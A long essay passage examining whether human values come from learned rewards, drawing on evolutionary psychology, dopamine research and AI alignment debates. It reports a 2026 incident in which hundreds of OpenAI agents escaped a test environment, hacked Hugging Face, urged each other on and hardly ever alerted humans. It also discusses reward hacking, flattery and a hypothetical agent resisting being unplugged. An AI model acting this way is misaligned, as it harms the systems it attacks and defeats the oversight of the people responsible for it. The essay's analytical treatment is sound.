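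The human case shows that a process can select for one thing over millions of years and produce minds that want other things. But it is only one case, and it does not show how often this happens or how bad the results would be for whoever set up the process. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book's argument rests on this analogy and not on evidence. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts humans as a success for evolution, measured by copies of their genes. There are more than eight billion people, but the United Nations estimated in 2024 that fertility in more than half of all countries was below 2.1 births per woman, roughly the level that keeps a population steady. Human drives served fitness very well for most of history and seem to serve it less well as technology improves. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs only the recent period, though that period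 is short compared with the rest of human history.

### Evolution or a single lifetime

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the analogy between evolution and AI training compares the wrong things. Each person starts life largely untrained and learns from their own rewards. An ancient hunter and a modern office worker are therefore two separate training runs with similar reward functions and different experiences, rather than one model trained in the Stone Age and released into the modern world. On this view, the office worker likes ice cream because she has eaten it and found it rewarding, not because she has carried an old goal into a new environment.

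Pope also points to a difference in scale between learning and evolution. If a brain makes two adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while selection takes one small step per generation. What the brain learned is then lost at death, except for what culture passes on. To repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build a learner whose training objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that built it, and let it run without supervision. Pope compares this to a car maker using landmines as hubcaps. He concludes that forecasts about AI should not appeal to evolution at all and that how a person's values form during life is a more informative comparison.

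In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this conclusion a leap. He argues that explaining one development in human history does not make evolution irrelevant to every other question, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases.

Pope is right that ice cream is weak evidence that a trained system will go astray in new surroundings. But his argument does not remove another difficulty the analogy illustrates, which is that a reward can depend only on what some mechanism detects. A tongue can detect sugar but not whether eating it will lead to more descendants, and a company can count approving clicks more easily than it can measure whether its chatbot improved anyone's life. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about flattery depends only on this limit, so it holds without the analogy to evolution.

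The comparison with a single lifetime may not be reassuring either. In Sripada's example, a man's inborn likings for company and athletic display led to a devotion to the Detroit Lions that nobody could have predicted from a list of human drives.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) also argues, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that evolution could not have directed human motivation at inclusive fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. AI models, by contrast, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they probably have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. Training can then strengthen a concern for honesty itself, whereas evolution had to use a stand-in for fitness. Carlsmith grants that a system can know what honesty means without caring about it.

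Biologists have known about inclusive fitness for decades, but hardly any of them have made it their goal. The concept arrived long after human drives evolved, and no inborn reward responds to it. An AI system, by contrast, may already understand honesty when it is rewarded for honest answers, so the human case is a poor guide to what it will learn.

Carlsmith still thinks that AI motives may well turn out strange. His main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that safety requires machines to follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue, which they might do without having exactly the right motives. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, yet many are reliable enough to use. He also argues that pessimists who count a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier. Even so,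 he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in machines smarter than people.

Heylighen's lesson from evolution is the opposite of the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Living things had to keep themselves alive and compete for resources, which gave them drives for survival and dominance. AI systems have no such history. Users and developers select them for usefulness, so he expects them to be submissive and worries more about flattery than rebellion. *The Selfish Machine*, by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, attributes the same argument to optimists about AI. The argument is a good reason not to assume that machines share the human desire for power, but a weaker reason to expect them to stay within their limits. Page mentions a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, which had no evolved drive to survive, escaped a test environment and hacked into the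 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Assumptions from evolutionary psychology

Some biologists are impatient with such arguments. After reading an online conversation between AI advocates, PZ Myers complained in *Biology don't care* (Pharyngula, 2026) that they used his field's concepts in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". *Darwin in the machine* (Nugen, 2025) examines stories that present AI as a new species under the same evolutionary pressures as living things. The argument about proxies doesn't require AI to be like a species, but it does require some claims about human beings, which Yudkowsky takes from evolutionary psychology.

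His phrase "adaptation-executers" comes from "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" (1992), by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of that field. They make three assumptions, and the reward model would work with a weaker version of each.

| Assumption | Tooby and Cosmides's version | What the reward model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised inborn mechanisms | The mind has many mechanisms, each adapted to one kind of problem | Specialised rewards, though the learning can be general |
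| A past environment | The mechanisms fit the lives of ancestral hunter-gatherers | Rewards that went together with fitness at some time in the past |
| A shared human nature | All people have the same basic design | Similar inborn rewards in most people |

Tooby and Cosmides argue that a completely general learner would fail because it could not find out what counts as success. Success in feeding differs from success in mating, and the effects on fitness come too late to learn from. An inborn reward function solves this problem by supplying the standards. Someone can therefore accept their argument and still think that one general learning system learns how to meet those standards.

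Their best-known evidence for specialised mechanisms comes from a puzzle with four cards. People see a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other" and must choose which cards to turn over to check it. Usually fewer than a quarter choose correctly. When the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must give something in return, around three-quarters do. Cosmides inferred that people have a mechanism for catching cheats.

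The philosopher David Buller disputes this in *Adapting Minds* (2005). He argues that the vowel rule describes a fact while the benefit rule states an obligation, and people may reason differently about obligations. Cosmides, Tooby and several colleagues had already reported in 2002 on a man with brain damage who reasoned much better about safety rules than about cheating, although both involve obligations. This supports their view, but he is only one patient. In any case, a mechanism for noticing cheats would not explain why people dislike them, which a reward function has to do.

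Buller objects to the second assumption, arguing that nobody knows enough about the social lives of Stone Age people to work out which problems shaped their minds. He adds that evolution did not stop when farming began. In several herding populations, the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread within the last ten thousand years. Evolutionary psychologists usually answer that this required only a small genetic change, whereas a complex new mechanism takes far longer to evolve. This is a good defence of the mechanisms they propose, but not of a fixed reward function. Making an existing reward somewhat stronger or weaker might also take only a small genetic change, so human rewards could have shifted a good deal since the Stone Age.

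Tooby and Cosmides argue from sexual reproduction that humans share a common nature. A complex mechanism needs many genes that work together, and each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. If people had different complex designs, their children would inherit incomplete mixtures of them. Buller replies that selection can preserve several types in one population if each type does better when it is rare. Tooby and Cosmides accept such cases but think that everyone carries the genes for all the types and that a simple switch determines which type develops, as happens with the two sexes. Their argument still allows the same mechanism to differ in strength from person to person. Two people may both find company rewarding, one ten times as much as the other, and live very different lives as a result.

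In a 2006 review, the philosopher Edouard Machery and the anthropologist Clark Barrett argued that Buller's critique fails as a whole. Subrena Smith's "Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?" (2020) presents a more basic difficulty, which she calls the matching problem. To explain a present-day mental mechanism by past selection, a researcher has to show that it matches a mechanism selection favoured in ancestral people, descends from that mechanism, and still has the same function. Minds leave no fossils, and Smith concludes that evolutionary psychologists have no way to show these things.

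Defenders answer that hearts rarely fossilise either, yet biologists are confident about what hearts evolved to do. Biologists infer this from how well the organ suits its task and from comparisons with other species. Both kinds of evidence exist for the taste for sugar. Newborn babies respond to sweetness with relaxed faces and sucking, before they could have learned that sugar is nourishing. Cats, whose ancestors lived on meat, have a broken gene for the sweet receptor and show no interest in sugar. The matching problem is therefore manageable for sugar, but it is much harder for a sense of justice or a love of music, where the function is disputed and there is often no close relative to compare. AI researchers tend to generalise from sugar and sex to human values as a whole, although the evidence for many of those values is much weaker.

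### Rewards that people learn from each other

Research on cultural evolution, the way habits and beliefs change as people copy each other, gives reason to doubt that each value needs its own inborn reward. Chilli peppers contain a chemical that activates pain receptors, and young children reject them, but in much of the world people grow up to love them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this example to show that culture can overcome an inborn dislike. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli, 2025) goes further and develops a theory of how values themselves evolve over history.

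Culture also complicates the story about contraception. In France, birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before modern contraceptives. Couples already had ways to limit their families, such as withdrawal, so a new invention cannot explain why they began to want fewer children. Some theorists of cultural evolution suggest that people imitate those with high status, who often postpone having children to get ahead. An evolutionary psychologist can reply that the pursuit of status is itself an old proxy for fitness. If so, an inborn drive explains why people imitate, but what they end up wanting still depends on their culture.

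Tooby and Cosmides argue that learning from other people also requires evolved mechanisms, since a child has to pick out whom to copy and what to ignore. The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a possible mechanism of this kind in *Tribal value acquisition*. Learning from prediction errors requires a person to try something first, but Carruthers argues that beliefs and expectations can also create a value in one step, before the person has any experience of the thing. He assumes that the mechanisms behind this are inborn and apparently unique to humans.

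A child who learns from her elders that her people do not eat a certain animal may come to find the meat disgusting in itself, even when she is alone and has never tasted it. Her community has then changed what counts as a reward or punishment for her, and evolution provided only the mechanism that made the change possible. If she merely expected disapproval for eating the meat, a defender of the reward model could say that only her value function had changed.

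## How the brain signals reward, and what inborn drives do

Genes and culture can affect what a person finds rewarding only by affecting how the brain responds to events. The most studied response is the firing of dopamine neurons, which many researchers take to be the brain's prediction error. If they are right, this explains how an animal learns from a reward such as juice, but not why juice is rewarding.

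### The prediction error in the brain

The prediction error is the reward an animal receives, plus the discounted reward it now expects, minus what it expected a moment earlier. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, a drop of juice worth 10 follows one step later, and the discount rate γ is 0.9. Let V be the animal's estimate of the reward that follows the light. Because the animal can't predict the light, its estimate just before the light stays at zero. The error is then 0.9 × V when the light comes on, and the value of the juice received minus V when the juice is due.

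| Stage | V | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Halfway through learning | 5 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| After learning | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice comes | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

During learning, the error moves from the juice to the light. If the juice then stops coming, the negative error lowers V again.

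Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this pattern with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice should have arrived. That moment came more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the time, so the monkey's brain must have been tracking when the juice was due.

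In these experiments, 55% to 80% of the neurons responded to rewards, with much the same response to juice as to a small piece of apple. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salty water did not produce the same burst. The neurons therefore seemed to signal a single number, how much better or worse things were than expected.

Recordings alone cannot show that the bursts cause learning, but an experiment using an effect called blocking provides better evidence. If a light already predicts food and an experimenter adds a sound, rats learn nothing about the sound because the food is no surprise. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used laser pulses to activate rats' dopamine neurons just as an expected reward arrived. These rats did learn about the added cue, as they should if the burst acts as an error signal.

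### Challenges to the account

The 1997 model is weak in its treatment of time. To predict juice one second after a light, it needs a separate signal for each moment since the light came on. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain does this. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can often explain a result that doesn't fit by changing the assumptions about how the animal represents its situation.

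In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a rival to the prediction-error account of dopamine. In their model, an animal starts from an important event, such as a drop of sugar water, and looks back for whatever came before it more often than chance would explain, rather than starting from a cue and correcting its forecast. Dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times, and the dopamine response to the drops grew with experience. If the mice were learning from prediction errors, the response should have shrunk, because they would come to expect some sugar in that box and each drop would surprise them a little less. A defender of the older account could reply that the response grew because the mice first had to learn which sounds and sensations meant that sugar had arrived.

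A 2025 experiment by Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues favours the prediction-error model. Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward, and the experimenters then added extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the original odour, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a second odour signalled the extra rewards, the licking and the dopamine response did not change. According to Qian and colleagues, Jeong's model cannot explain this difference, but a prediction-error model can if it also represents the time between trials.

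Other results do not fit easily with the simplest version of the theory. In the textbook model, learning depends on how many times the cue and the reward occur together. Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues reported in 2026 that when rewards came ten times further apart, mice needed only about a tenth as many to learn. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found in 2025 that dopamine in one part of the mouse striatum, a region beneath the cortex, tracks how unexpected the animal's own movement was. Through that signal, a mouse learns to repeat what it has often done, whether or not a reward follows.

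Dopamine's role in learning is therefore much better established than any one equation for it, and not all dopamine activity is related to reward. The claim about learning is still reasonably well supported, because it does not depend on the brain using exactly the engineers' rule. Both Jeong's model and the older one also assume that the brain already treats sugar as important, and neither explains why.

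### Wanting without liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge, a proponent of the incentive-sensitisation theory, has spent decades collecting evidence against the idea that dopamine is the pleasure an animal gets from sugar. In this work, he uses the fact that rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter.

Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine neurons that supply certain regions of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as other rats did. Mice with a mutation that raises dopamine levels ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment. To increase the lip-licking, researchers had to stimulate small "hotspots" in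 the brain with opioid-like chemicals.

Berridge therefore separates "wanting", the pull of a reward or its cue, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. He uses the quotation marks because a rat's face shows how it reacts, not what it feels. But evidence from people also supports the distinction. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, rate sweet tastes about as pleasant as healthy people do.

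Wanting may also be separable from learning. Siobhan Robinson and colleagues studied mice that could not make dopamine and were active only because they had been given caffeine. The mice showed no preference for the side of a maze that held food. When the experimenters later restored their dopamine, the mice went to the correct side, so they had evidently learned without dopamine where the food was. This is consistent with Steinberg's result, because dopamine can be sufficient for one kind of learning and unnecessary for another.

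In a person, learning from a reward, wanting the next one and enjoying it can vary separately. Someone with an addiction, for example, can want a drug more each year while enjoying it less. A standard reinforcement learning agent has no equivalent of these divisions. The claim that people want reward is therefore ambiguous, because "reward" could refer to any of the three.

### Why a meal rewards only a hungry person

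Nothing outside an animal delivers reward the way a video game delivers points, so its brain has to calculate reward from sensations. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?*

The brain responds to more than the taste of food. *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reports on a newly described pathway in which specialised neurons trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The pathway allows the brain to associate flavours with nutrients, so a diet drink may trigger one inborn signal but not another.

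The body's needs matter too. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a formula for this in 2014. The body has a setpoint for each need, such as a certain level of energy or water, and the size of the need grows with the distance from that setpoint. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the need:

reward = need before − need after

Suppose the setpoint for energy is 10, a meal adds 4, and the need is the square of the distance from the setpoint.

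| Person | Energy before and after the meal | Need before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 4, then 8 | 6² = 36, then 2² = 4 | +32 |
| Slightly hungry | 7, then 11 | 3² = 9, then 1² = 1 | +8 |
| Full | 10, then 14 | 0, then 4² = 16 | −16 |

The same meal is a large reward for a hungry person and a punishment for a full one. The distance from the body's setpoints can also combine several needs. Juechems and Summerfield describe an animal that is very hungry and very thirsty. It prefers one unit of food and one of water to two units of food, because the mixture brings it closer to both setpoints.

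Abel and Ho's runner did best by slowing down so that it could improve again, but an agent using Keramati and Gutkin's formula gains nothing by creating a need and then reducing it, because the formula gives a negative reward when the need grows. Going from 10 to 4 gives a reward of −36, and going back up gives +36. If the recovery takes place one step after the loss and γ is 0.9, the later reward counts for only 32.4. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, maximising this reward is the same as keeping the discounted total of future need as low as possible.

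A reward maximiser therefore need not be insatiable. An agent at all its setpoints can gain only by staying there, unlike the pebble collector in *Reward is enough*, which always gains from another pebble. The agent is still a maximiser in the formal sense, but its reward has a ceiling. This ceiling does not guarantee modest behaviour, because an agent that is full now but plans for next winter can always make future hunger slightly less likely by storing more food and guarding it better.

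A bodily need can also change what an animal wants before it has learned anything new. In an experiment that Mike Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, rats learned that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They hated the water and kept away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while craving it. A stored estimate of the lever's value could not explain this, because every past experience with the lever had been bad.

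Simple setpoints do not explain all eating. Most people have eaten dessert when they were already full, which suggests sweetness is rewarding even when the body doesn't need food. Byrnes argues in *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback* that the usual diagram of a sensor, a setpoint and an error signal is too specific for the brain. He gives the example of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. A hormone from an empty stomach excites these neurons, and another hormone, Peptide YY, inhibits them. When an animal is undernourished, its brain makes food more rewarding and also reduces growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain.

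Juechems and Summerfield extend setpoints to goals such as financial stability, professional status and moral worth. They propose that people acquire these setpoints during life and feel the distance from them much as they feel hunger. This fits someone who works until she has saved enough for a house, but it is less clear what it explains about someone who doubles her target each time she reaches it. If people can set and reset their own setpoints, the theory also has to explain why they choose one over another, which was the original question about reward.

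### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

In *Two subsystems*, a post last revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which computes rewards and sends them to the learning subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and the striatum and, by his estimate, takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its outputs are useless at the start of life and improve through experience. The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its circuits are largely inborn, and they also produce some reactions directly, such as goosebumps in the cold.

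On this view, a squirrel and a human can have broadly similar learning machinery and still learn very different things, because the squirrel gets reward for burying nuts and the human for social status. Byrnes admits that this example is oversimplified. He also distinguishes inborn drives from explicit goals. "I want to get out of debt" is an explicit goal that arises from inborn drives and everything the person has learned about money.

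Each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. For example, a mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, because the shape is probably a bird. Genes can connect this escape reaction to the superior colliculus, a second, mostly inborn visual system in the brainstem, because its layout is predictable. They cannot connect it to the visual cortex, which learns its patterns from scratch, so the neurons that detect such shapes may differ from mouse to mouse.

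Counts of cell types provide evidence for the division between learning and steering regions. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint from February 2026, draws on recent atlases of the whole mouse brain that distinguish thousands of types of neuron. Most of the variety is in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and nearby regions, even though the cortex has far more neurons. As learning regions get larger, they mostly add copies of the same cell types, whereas in steering regions the number of types rises steeply with the number of neurons. This makes sense if learning requires many copies of one general circuit, while inborn drives require a special circuit for each job.

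This is suggestive, but the variety could have another cause. The same regions control breathing, body temperature and swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles. These functions would need special circuits even if the regions had nothing to do with reward. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* also cites more direct evidence. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in these regions produces thirst, itch, nausea or the effects of social isolation. Case studies describe patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. Such cases are few, but they suggest that the steering regions can influence social emotions as well as bodily needs.

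Puberty, body fat and social dominance all change how strong the steering subsystem's drives are, so the subsystem is not quite a fixed reward function. This is one reason to think of "the human reward function" as a set of rules that also take the body's condition into account, as Keramati and Gutkin's formula does.

### How genes could reward a learned concept

Inborn detectors can pick up sugar and looming shadows, but not most of what adults care about. Turner described this problem in his 2022 essay "Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome". A person's concept of death forms through learning, probably at no predictable place in the brain, so genes cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. He compared this to the problem of finding the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network.

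Sutskever raised the same puzzle in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He found it easy to see how evolution could make people want food that smells good, since a smell is a chemical. But he found it mysterious that evolution also made people care about their social standing, which the brain has to work out from a lot of information. He considered whether genes might reward activity in a fixed brain region that handles social matters, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain can develop the missing functions in the other half.

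Byrnes's solution relies on prediction. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains it with laughter. An inborn circuit in the hypothalamus makes a baby laugh at a slight sign of danger when the baby is otherwise safe, as in tickling. Elsewhere in the brain, a small circuit learns to predict laughter. It starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem, then strengthens the useful connections and weakens the others. Over the years, it comes to respond to peekaboo, then to jokes, and eventually to an awkward silence in a meeting. The genes do not have to specify where the concept of an awkward silence will form, because the circuit learns which inputs predict laughter.

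Byrnes calls these circuits Thought Assessors and thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting a different inborn reaction. The steering subsystem receives these predictions and can use them to decide what to reward. This would explain the salt experiment. One assessor predicted something bad from the lever, and another predicted the taste of salt. When the rats' bodies needed salt, the steering subsystem could act on the second prediction instead of the first.

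Asterisk gives further evidence that rewards can depend on learned information. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes to the remembered song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, as one would expect if a brain trains many separate predictors.

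None of this shows that people have an assessor for shame or justice. Asterisk's essay supports the theory but says that its details are far from validated and that testing them would probably require large brain-mapping projects. The theory also has an internal difficulty, because if jokes never came with the inborn trigger for laughter, a predictor that kept learning should eventually stop responding to them. Byrnes answers that the steering subsystem sometimes accepts a prediction as correct unless it has information to the contrary, so a reaction can survive long after its original trigger has gone.

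That answer affects the claim about evolution. If the steering subsystem rewards thoughts partly based on learned predictions, two people with the same genes can end up with different rewards, not just different estimates of how to get them. Evolution would have supplied a procedure for producing rewards, and experience would determine much of what is rewarded. The same mechanism might underlie Carruthers's cases, in which a child comes to be disgusted by meat she has never tasted. It also makes the reward function harder to distinguish from the value function than it is in a computer program, where the two are clearly separate.

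### From human drives to machine design

If a few inborn circuits keep a large, flexible brain seeking food and companionship, engineers might try to build something similar into machines, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador recommends in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026). He begins with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents. Before running code on Hugging Face's servers, one agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, but it continued after another agent urged it to. A few agents quit, but almost none tried to alert a human.

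Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care. By his definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. Developers train language models mostly on huge amounts of text and reward helpful, harmless behaviour only in a final round, which Zador regards as a superficial layer that is easy to remove. In a brain, by contrast, a small set of wants durably controls a much larger cognitive system.

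The distinction between knowing and caring is useful, and it does not require machines to have feelings. But hunger shows only that a drive can be durable, not that it is good. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* notes that caribou still time their migration by the length of the day, although climate change has changed when the plants they eat grow. A drive that an agent cannot be persuaded to abandon is an advantage only if the designers chose the right drive. Drives also don't control people completely, since some people go on hunger strikes.

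Hunger also has a convenient trigger in the body's energy supply, whereas no hormone signals unauthorised harm. A designer who wants a machine to care about such harm faces Turner's puzzle, but has some advantages over evolution. The machine probably has the concept already, as Carlsmith argues, and developers can search for it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic located representations of many concepts inside a Claude model and changed its behaviour by adjusting them. But if developers penalised a model whenever its representation of harm became active, it might learn to do harm without activating that representation.

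At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" so that they would still care about people once they were smarter. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He did not know how to build such instincts, but thought it essential to find out.

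Experiments on mice provide good evidence that a brain can contain a drive to care for young. In 2014, Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified a group of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that parental behaviour depends on. Mice took worse care of pups after the researchers destroyed these neurons, and males that would normally attack pups groomed them instead when the neurons were activated. This supports Hinton's assumption that caring can be a separate component and need not follow from intelligence.

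The analogy is weaker for safety. The primatologist Sarah Hrdy has documented how often mothers, including human ones, neglect or abandon infants when food or help is scarce, so the instinct can fail when a baby most needs it. It also depends on cues that can mislead. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks several times their own size because an open mouth and a loud call are enough to trigger feeding. A mother also decides what is good for her baby, often against its wishes. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, rejected Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

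Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own plan. LeCun wants machines that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to hardwired guardrails, which he compares to animal instincts. He said the two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, alongside simpler rules such as not running people over. His 2022 design includes a fixed "intrinsic cost", a learned critic that predicts future cost, and a model of the world for planning. The design closely resembles Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which inborn circuits supply rewards and learned circuits predict them.

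Byrnes nevertheless argued in 2023 that LeCun's design leaves the main problem unsolved. Engineers can build and test the detector for people and collisions that a rule against running people over needs, but no one knows how to write a fixed cost that amounts to empathy. In *Two subsystems*, he sorts possible drives into three groups, the first being those that general intelligence may require, such as curiosity, the second those that people happen to have, and the third those unlike anything in an animal. He puts social instincts in the second group because some sociopaths lack the usual ones and are still highly capable. A company could therefore build a very intelligent machine whose only drive was to increase its bank balance, and Byrnes expects inhuman motives of this kind by default.

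He concludes that researchers should find out exactly how human social drives work. *Social drives 1* describes his attempt, which includes a hypothesised circuit for compassion and spite. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador suggests also drawing on the social instincts that people have harnessed by domesticating animals. Breeders changed animals' drives without understanding their brains, but they had many generations to remove aggressive animals and were always more intelligent than the animals they bred.

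Some engineers are building agents with needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews programs that use Keramati and Gutkin's approach to keep several internal quantities in balance, including some that learn from images and control simulated bodies. These agents need no external reward. *Artificial Id* (2026) reports an experiment in which an adaptive drive arose separately from any general reasoning and without a task. It proposes connecting such a drive to a modern reasoning system inside a lasting safety boundary, but tests neither the combination nor the boundary.

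Engineers who copy hunger too closely in an AI might give it a motive to survive. An agent rewarded for keeping its own battery charged, for example, has a direct reason to resist anyone who unplugs it. Today's chatbots may not pose this danger. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about machines developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

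Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, doubts that copying the brain's reward functions could make a machine care about anything, and calls it "precisely half the story". In his view, living things are driven by the spontaneous activity of their own matter, and rewards only constrain that activity. A digital computer suppresses such activity to run its code reliably, so he concludes that a simulated agent has constraints but no motivation of its own. He thinks this predicts reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera.

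People hack their own rewards in much the same way when they drink diet soda or take drugs, so reward hacking cannot show that a system lacks real motivation. Kiefer may still be right that today's machines do not care about anything in the sense that living things do. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face still did damage, and Zador's less demanding definition of caring is the relevant one for preventing such damage.

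## Whether learning from reward makes people stimulus-response agents

Some critics think the reward model treats people as creatures that past rewards have trained to react in fixed ways. A monkey that learns from bursts of dopamine, for example, may only be repeating whatever it did just before it got juice. The criticism has some historical basis, because reinforcement learning took its central idea from psychologists who described animals in much the same way.

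### From puzzle boxes to computer programs

In the 1890s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes with food in view outside. A cat would scratch and bite at everything until it happened to claw the string or loop that opened the door. On later attempts it escaped faster, for instance in 6 or 7 seconds instead of 300. In 1911, Thorndike summed up such results as the law of effect, which says that satisfaction after a response strengthens the connection between the situation and the response, and discomfort weakens it. On this theory, being in the box is enough to make a practised cat claw the loop, even if the cat doesn't expect food.

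John B. Watson, who launched behaviourism with a manifesto in 1913, wanted psychology to study only observable behaviour. He thought he could explain how the cat learns to open the door without referring to its satisfaction. Every successful attempt ends with the movement that opens the door, so the cat makes that movement more often and more recently than any other, and Watson thought this was enough for the cat to learn it. *The Basic Findings In Instrumental/Operant Conditioning*, an online textbook chapter, treats his disagreement with Thorndike as the forerunner of a long debate about what learning requires.

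B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, again made consequences central to explaining behaviour. He studied "operants", actions that an animal produces spontaneously and then repeats more or less often depending on what follows. He and his colleagues tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. When the pigeon didn't swipe, they rewarded it for looking at the ball, then for movements closer and closer to a swipe. Within minutes it was knocking the ball against the walls. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) applied the same principles to human speech.

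Computer scientists adopted the law of effect early. In 1948, Alan Turing described a machine that would choose at random when it had no instruction for a situation, then cancel the choice after a pain signal or make it permanent after a pleasure signal. Temporal-difference learning later drew on another finding about animals, that a stimulus which regularly precedes food becomes rewarding itself. *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) reports that Sutton studied psychology before he worked on AI and felt that this gave him a "secret weapon". It also describes a puzzle raised by the biologist Johan Lind, that biologists tend to dismiss learning by association as too simple to explain clever animals, while people celebrate it for producing humanlike behaviour in computers. If a simple learning rule can produce complicated behaviour, we cannot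 infer what reinforcement learning agents are like from the method's origins.

### The charge against "Reward is enough"

Vacslav Glukhov (2022), an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, argues that "Reward is enough" revives radical behaviourism, as Skinner called his own position. Glukhov's paper, which shares the title *Reward is not enough* with Lambert's article, matches the terms of the two fields:

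| Behaviourism | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Stimulus | State |
| Response | Action |
| Reinforcement and punishment | Positive and negative reward |
| Operant conditioning | Improving the policy |

Silver and colleagues address behaviourism in half a sentence, saying that reinforcement learning differs from it by allowing an agent to construct and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that Skinner allowed internal states too. Skinner thought that people's genes and past reinforcement explain what they do, and that the thoughts and feelings they notice in themselves are "collateral products" of both.

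Sutton gave a fuller answer in his AIhub interview, though he admitted that he had never studied the old controversy carefully. As he understood it, behaviourists refused to talk about what goes on inside an animal, whereas researchers in his field study it. He also said that reward defines the problem an agent has to solve, but not how the agent solves it. He was happy for agents to use models of the world.

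Glukhov is right about Skinner, so an internal state is not enough to distinguish the two positions. The matching terms do not settle much either, because they describe the agent's inputs, outputs and training signal, and any planning would happen between input and output.

Glukhov also compares the reward maximiser with *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economic theory who always pursues wealth by the most effective means. Real people do not fit this picture. He argues that a typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit, and that many criminals would do better in ordinary work. Such people could learn the rewards by trial and error only if they started many companies or committed many serious crimes. Glukhov thinks people rely instead on rules of thumb and social norms, and commit themselves to a business, a marriage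 or a friendship even when the results are discouraging.

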